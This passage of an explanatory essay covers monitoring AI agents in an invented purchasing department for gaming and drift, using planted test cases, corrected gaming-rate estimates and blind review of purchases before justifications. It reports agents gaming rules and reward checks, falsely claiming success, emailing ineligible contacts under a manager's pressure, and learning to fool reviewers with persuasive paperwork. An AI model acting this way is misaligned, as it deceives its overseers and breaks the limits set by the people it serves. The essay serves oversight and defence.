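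Suppose it reviews only the 500 departures and a random 5% of the other 9,500 purchases, for a total of 975 reviews. Among the departures, it finds 80 of the 100 bad purchases and wrongly flags 20 good ones. The random sample of 475 should contain about 10 gamed purchases, of which it finds 8, and it wrongly flags about 23 of the rest.

| What the monitor does | Purpose reviews | Bad purchases found, out of 300 | Good purchases flagged |
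|---|---|---|---|
| Literal check alone | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Purpose review of everything | 10,000 | 240 | 485 |
| Literal check on everything, purpose review of departures and 5% of the rest | 975 | 88 | 43 |

A model could read all 10,000 purchases cheaply, but someone would then have to follow up 725 flags a month instead of 131. The combined design is a poor way to catch gamed purchases, since it misses 192 of the 200, but its random sample lets the monitor estimate how many gamed purchases there are, provided that the reviewer sees related orders together.

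### Estimating the gaming rate

The reviewer flags about 31 of the 475 sampled purchases, or 6.6%. Most of these are false alarms, so the monitor has to correct for them. If *g* is the share of purchases that the department gamed, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is

*p* = *sg* + *f*(1 − *g*).

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.021.

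The estimate is 2.1% of 9,500 purchases, or about 200, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when *s* equals *f*, because the test is then positive equally often for people with and without the disease.

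The estimate is also imprecise. With *n* sampled purchases, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*s* − *f*), which is about 1.5 percentage points for one month. One month's sample therefore isn't enough to distinguish a gaming rate of 2% from zero or 4%. Over a year, the sample grows to 5,700 purchases and the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, but two yearly estimates still have to differ by about 1.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

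A monitor that wants to catch gaming as well as measure it should add targeted reviews to the random sample instead of replacing part of it. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,500 purchases fall just under the $10,000 limit and include 180 of the 200 gamed ones. If the monitor uses 300 of its 475 reviews on these, it will find about 29 gamed purchases instead of 8. But only 175 reviews are left for the other 8,000 purchases, where false alarms outnumber the few real cases, and the standard error of the monthly total rises from about 144 purchases to about 183.

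These standard errors assume that the monitor knows *s* and *f* exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from purchases whose true status it has established some other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that includes this uncertainty. With *m*₀ known good purchases and *m*₁ known bad ones, it is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *g*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)².

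With 200 known good purchases and 200 known bad ones, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds an error of about 2 points, while uncertainty about sensitivity adds less than 0.1. The false-alarm rate matters more because nearly all the purchases in the sample are good. For the most precise estimate, the monitor would need about 25 known good purchases for every known bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot set, such as ten of each, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

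A constant mistake in estimating these error rates does little harm to a trend, but a change in the reviewer's true rates can distort it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions, with a third model marking their answers. On biology questions, one marker's sensitivity exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.38 for one model's answers but by 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on one model could make the worse model appear better, with high confidence.

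A drift monitor compares two periods instead of two models, but it has the same problem. If the department's agents, paperwork or typical purchases have changed, last year's figures for the reviewer may no longer apply.

### Testing the reviewer with planted cases

Suppose the department learns to write more persuasive files, and the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% without anyone noticing. The monitor still puts 80% into the formula, so its estimate of gaming halves to about 1.0%, although the department is gaming as many purchases as before.

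Persuasive files may also reduce false alarms, since explanations tend to make model judges more lenient about both right and wrong answers. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2.5% at the same time, the estimate would be about −2.3%. Since a rate can't be negative, the monitor could at least tell that its reviewer had changed.

A monitor also should not be reassured when a reviewer finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked deployed transaction agents and found only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people found. In one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true rate of problems from that result, because the judge would flag nothing whether there were no problems or it had missed them all.

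The invented reviewer may also be better than many real ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell agents' false claims of success from true ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rank a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The invented reviewer, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, would score 0.875.

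Real reviewers can come close to the example's accuracy when they are asked narrower questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

The monitor can test its reviewer by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center has done this with its analysts since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, prepares the cases. Staff invent names and addresses, copy the packaging that the police use, and send the evidence through the police property room. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 cases. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised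 only 51 as tests.

For the purchasing department, the monitor could write 20 gamed purchases a month and slip them into the reviewer's queue. If the reviewer's sensitivity is still 80%, it should catch about 16. The monitor could raise an alarm when the reviewer catches 11 or fewer, which would happen only about 1% of the time if sensitivity were unchanged. If sensitivity had halved to 40%, the alarm would go off about 94% of the time. So 20 planted cases can be enough to detect a large loss of sensitivity. Estimating the gaming rate precisely also requires many purchases known to be good, which the monitor can get by thoroughly auditing real ones.

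Planted cases have to look real. Many airports project stored images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags and record how often screeners spot them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average detection rate of 88% at one airport. But when screeners rated a sample of the images, 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught about 82% of the others, so the flaw may not have inflated the result much. Unrealistic cases could matter more for a model reviewer if all the planted purchases shared a detail that real ones lacked.

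The frequency of planted cases can also affect the result. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. In the invented sample, about 2% of purchases are gamed, and adding 20 planted cases raises this to about 6%. A test set in which half the purchases are gamed could therefore overstate how well a human reviewer does on real work. A model that judges each purchase in a fresh session cannot notice how rare gamed purchases are, but a model that reads them in batches might.

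The monitor also needs a rule for counting "unclear" verdicts. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners in the Houston laboratory's firearms section made no false matches or false exclusions when they compared bullets and cartridge cases from planted cases. But when the items came from different guns, the examiners called 74% of the comparisons inconclusive. That can be the right answer when the evidence is poor. But if a drift monitor counts "unclear" as a pass, a reviewer that answers "unclear" for half of the gamed purchases has a sensitivity of at most 50%.

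Good results on planted cases don't guarantee good results on real ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. Passing is necessary for any claim of accuracy, but an instrument that passes may still give wrong readings in the field. To detect whether persuasive paperwork sways reviewers, the monitor should also give its planted purchases the kind of paperwork the department currently writes. A reviewer might easily catch a split order in a bare file but miss it in a polished one.

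### Judging the act before its justification

A reviewer who judges the purchase before seeing the department's justification is less likely to be swayed by it. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner studies the evidence before seeing other relevant information that could bias the result. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its mistaken fingerprint identification of a man named Mayfield.

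Outside information can change even an expert's reading of the same evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

A justification can also contain useful information, so discarding it altogether would be a mistake. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. On one set of factual questions, a small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 86% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got better at spotting wrong answers when it saw the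 reasoning, accepting 8% instead of 29%, but it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%.

Every judge also became more likely to accept wrong answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning. Even a strong reviewer may therefore accept wrong answers from a strong department.

Two reviewers could instead each give a verdict. The first sees the purchase, the instructions and any facts the monitor has independently confirmed, but not the justification. The monitor records this verdict so that nobody can change it. The second reviewer then reads the justification and gives another verdict.

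The monitor should use the first verdict to measure drift and the second to decide what to do about a particular purchase. If the second verdict clears a purchase that failed the first, the reviewer should name the new fact that changed the verdict, and the monitor should check it. Suppose justifications overturn 10% of failing verdicts one year and 40% the next, while the number of reversals based on a confirmed new fact stays the same. The department has probably become more persuasive without making better purchases.

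### Requiring both checks to pass

AI developers can also combine the two tests during training. In August 2025, Guo, Liang and colleagues published *IFDecorator*, a method for training models to follow instructions. A model gets a reward only if its answer passes two checks. In the first, programs test things such as length and format, and a language model applies criteria such as style. In the second, called IntentCheck, a language model judges whether the answer does what the user wanted.

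The researchers also wrote trap instructions that make a shortcut easy. In one, the model must write a blog title inside double angle brackets, and the example given is the word "title" in brackets. A model that copies the example passes the format check without writing a title. They kept the traps out of training because a model rewarded for avoiding them might learn to pass the test while still taking shortcuts elsewhere.

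Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the share of traps that models fell for from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came from programs alone, the share peaked at 65.74%. The best model trained with both checks scored 87.43% on IFEval, a standard test of literal instruction-following. A version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% but took far more shortcuts.

The traps test for four known shortcuts, such as copied placeholders and meaningless repetition, so a model could avoid all of them and still miss the user's intent in another way. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the results support adding an intent check to a literal one, and a 7-billion-parameter model was enough to make the intent check useful.

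Rewarding only what passes both checks sorts cases the same way as raising an alarm whenever either check fails, but the two rules have different consequences. During training, withholding a reward from one good answer does little harm because the model will make many more attempts. But a purchasing department that could buy only what passed both checks could never buy the emergency pump.

In the invented month, requiring both checks to pass would block 260 of the 300 bad purchases. It would also block 865 good ones, including all 400 justified departures. If the rule only raised an alarm, those 865 purchases would get a closer look, which would take time but wouldn't stop urgent purchases. Blocking therefore suits only actions that are hard to undo and can safely wait.

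Raising an alarm only when both checks fail would produce far fewer false alarms, about 20 a month. But it would catch only 80 bad purchases, none of them gamed.

### From single purchases to drift

To measure drift, the monitor tracks the literal pass rate alongside a purpose score, which is its corrected estimate of the share of purchases that serve the aim. Suppose the invented department changes over a year like this:

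| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the words, serves the aim | 9,300 | 9,250 |
| Gamed | 200 | 500 |
| Justified departure | 400 | 200 |
| Breaks both | 100 | 50 |
| **Literal pass rate** | 95% | 97.5% |
| **Purpose score** | 97% | 94.5% |

The literal pass rate has risen while the purpose score has fallen, which suggests that the department is learning to game its rules. If the pass rate fell while the purpose score held steady, the rules might no longer suit the work, or the reviewer might be accepting more excuses. The planted cases would help the monitor tell which explanation is right.

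The size of the gap can be misleading. If gamed purchases and justified departures both rose by 200, both rates would fall by two points and the gap wouldn't change. The monitor should report the two counts separately.

Changes may appear in what agents consider before they appear in what agents do. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong investment firm whose AI agent had to email existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A manager then sent six messages complaining that the agent was reaching too few people, without permitting it to relax any limit. In all 15 runs, the agent searched for contacts outside the limits, but it emailed ineligible people in only 4. (The abstract gives 2, which the results section reports for a shorter series of three messages.)

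A purchasing monitor could likewise count draft orders just under $10,000, including those the department never places. These searches and drafts are weaker evidence than completed acts, since an agent may look at an option to reject it. The experiment didn't test whether a rise in such searches comes before a rise in violations.

The same experiment suggests that which limits an agent drops can depend on the firm's data. In one version, the agent ignored investor status but respected consent, which raised the number of eligible contacts from 14 to 94. In another, ignoring investor status would have yielded only 19 contacts and ignoring consent 140, and the agent ignored consent in every run. Voroshilov concludes that the agent dropped whichever limit was easiest to relax, regardless of legal seriousness. But ignoring consent would also have yielded 140 contacts in the first version, more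 than the 94 the agent got. The agent may have ignored consent only when ignoring another limit would not have yielded enough contacts. Either way, a change in an organization's circumstances could change which rules it breaks, even if its agents stay the same.

An organization can also drift by failing to act. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) says that drift through inaction is more frequent than drift through action. Its example is an investment agent told to return to a carbon-neutral goal that doesn't sell its polluting stocks. A review of purchases can't show that the department no longer looks for new suppliers or cancels bad contracts, so the monitor has to count those activities too.

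The direction of departures can also indicate drift. The same source describes agents that start to pursue intermediate ends, such as raising money for a larger mission. An organization may similarly drift towards whatever increases its own budget or freedom of action. For each departure, the monitor can record whether it left the department with more money, fewer approvals to seek, wider access to systems or longer contracts.

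Suppose 40 departures in a year changed the department's budget and 30 of them increased it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 30 or more increases would occur about once in 900 years. But increases may be more likely, because emergencies usually cost extra and nearly any departure from a procedure gives an organization more freedom. Comparing the share of increases with the department's own past or with a similar department is more informative. A rise from 55% to 75%, with no increase in emergencies, would need explaining.

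All these measures compare the department's conduct with the principals' aims, so the department must not be able to change those aims. Otherwise it could redefine each departure as compliance, and the measured drift would be zero. The principals should keep a short statement of aims where the department can read it but not edit it. The department can propose amendments, but only the principals can adopt them.

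Giving agents the statement may also reduce drift. When Voroshilov removed the limits from the agent's instructions and sent the same six messages, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs instead of 4. The experiment used one simulated firm and mainly one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but writing down the aims takes little effort.

### When reviews are gamed or aims go out of date

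A department that can game a literal rule can also learn to game the purpose review. It can study which purchases the reviewer flagged and write its next files to avoid being flagged. Random sampling makes it harder for the department to know which purchases to disguise, but it can still disguise all of them.

Principals can slow this learning by not training or selecting agents on the reviewer's verdicts and by telling the department only about the cases that need action. They can't stop it entirely, because the department has to learn about some of its mistakes to correct them.

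Planted cases test whether the reviewer still catches familiar kinds of gaming, but they may not test for new kinds. If half of the department's gaming takes a new form that the reviewer catches only 20% of the time, the planted cases still give a sensitivity of 80%, but the true sensitivity is 50%. The estimated gaming rate is then 1.3% instead of 2.1%.

To find new forms of gaming, the monitor needs some reviews that don't depend on the usual reviewer. Each month, people could audit 20 purchases chosen at random from those that followed the wording of the instructions, calling suppliers and tracing payments. At a gaming rate of 2.1%, these audits would include about five gamed purchases a year. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but any that the regular reviewer had passed could serve as models for new planted cases.

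Another objection is that fixed aims go out of date. If a war or trade dispute made supplies unreliable, a department told only to buy cheaply and fairly might serve its principals badly. If it started paying more for dependable suppliers, the monitor would record drift, although the principals might approve.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found no settled way to tell acceptable adaptation from drift. They recommend measuring a new baseline when a system changes, setting conditions under which old evidence expires, and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

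Principals could apply this to their statement of aims by giving each aim an owner and a renewal date. If the date passes without a decision, the old aim should stay in force and the monitor should report that the decision is overdue. Otherwise the department could gain freedom simply because its principals were busy. When the principals amend an aim, the monitor can rescore old purchases under the new version, as it would after a rule change.

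New baselines can hide slow drift. Suppose gaming rises by 0.3 percentage points a year. If the monitor compares each year only with the one before, the rise will be too small to detect, because two yearly estimates have to differ by about 1.2 points to be distinguished from chance. After five years the total increase is 1.5 points, which a comparison with the original baseline would probably detect. The monitor should therefore keep the original baseline and add a new one only when the principals change their aims, not whenever the department changes its behaviour.
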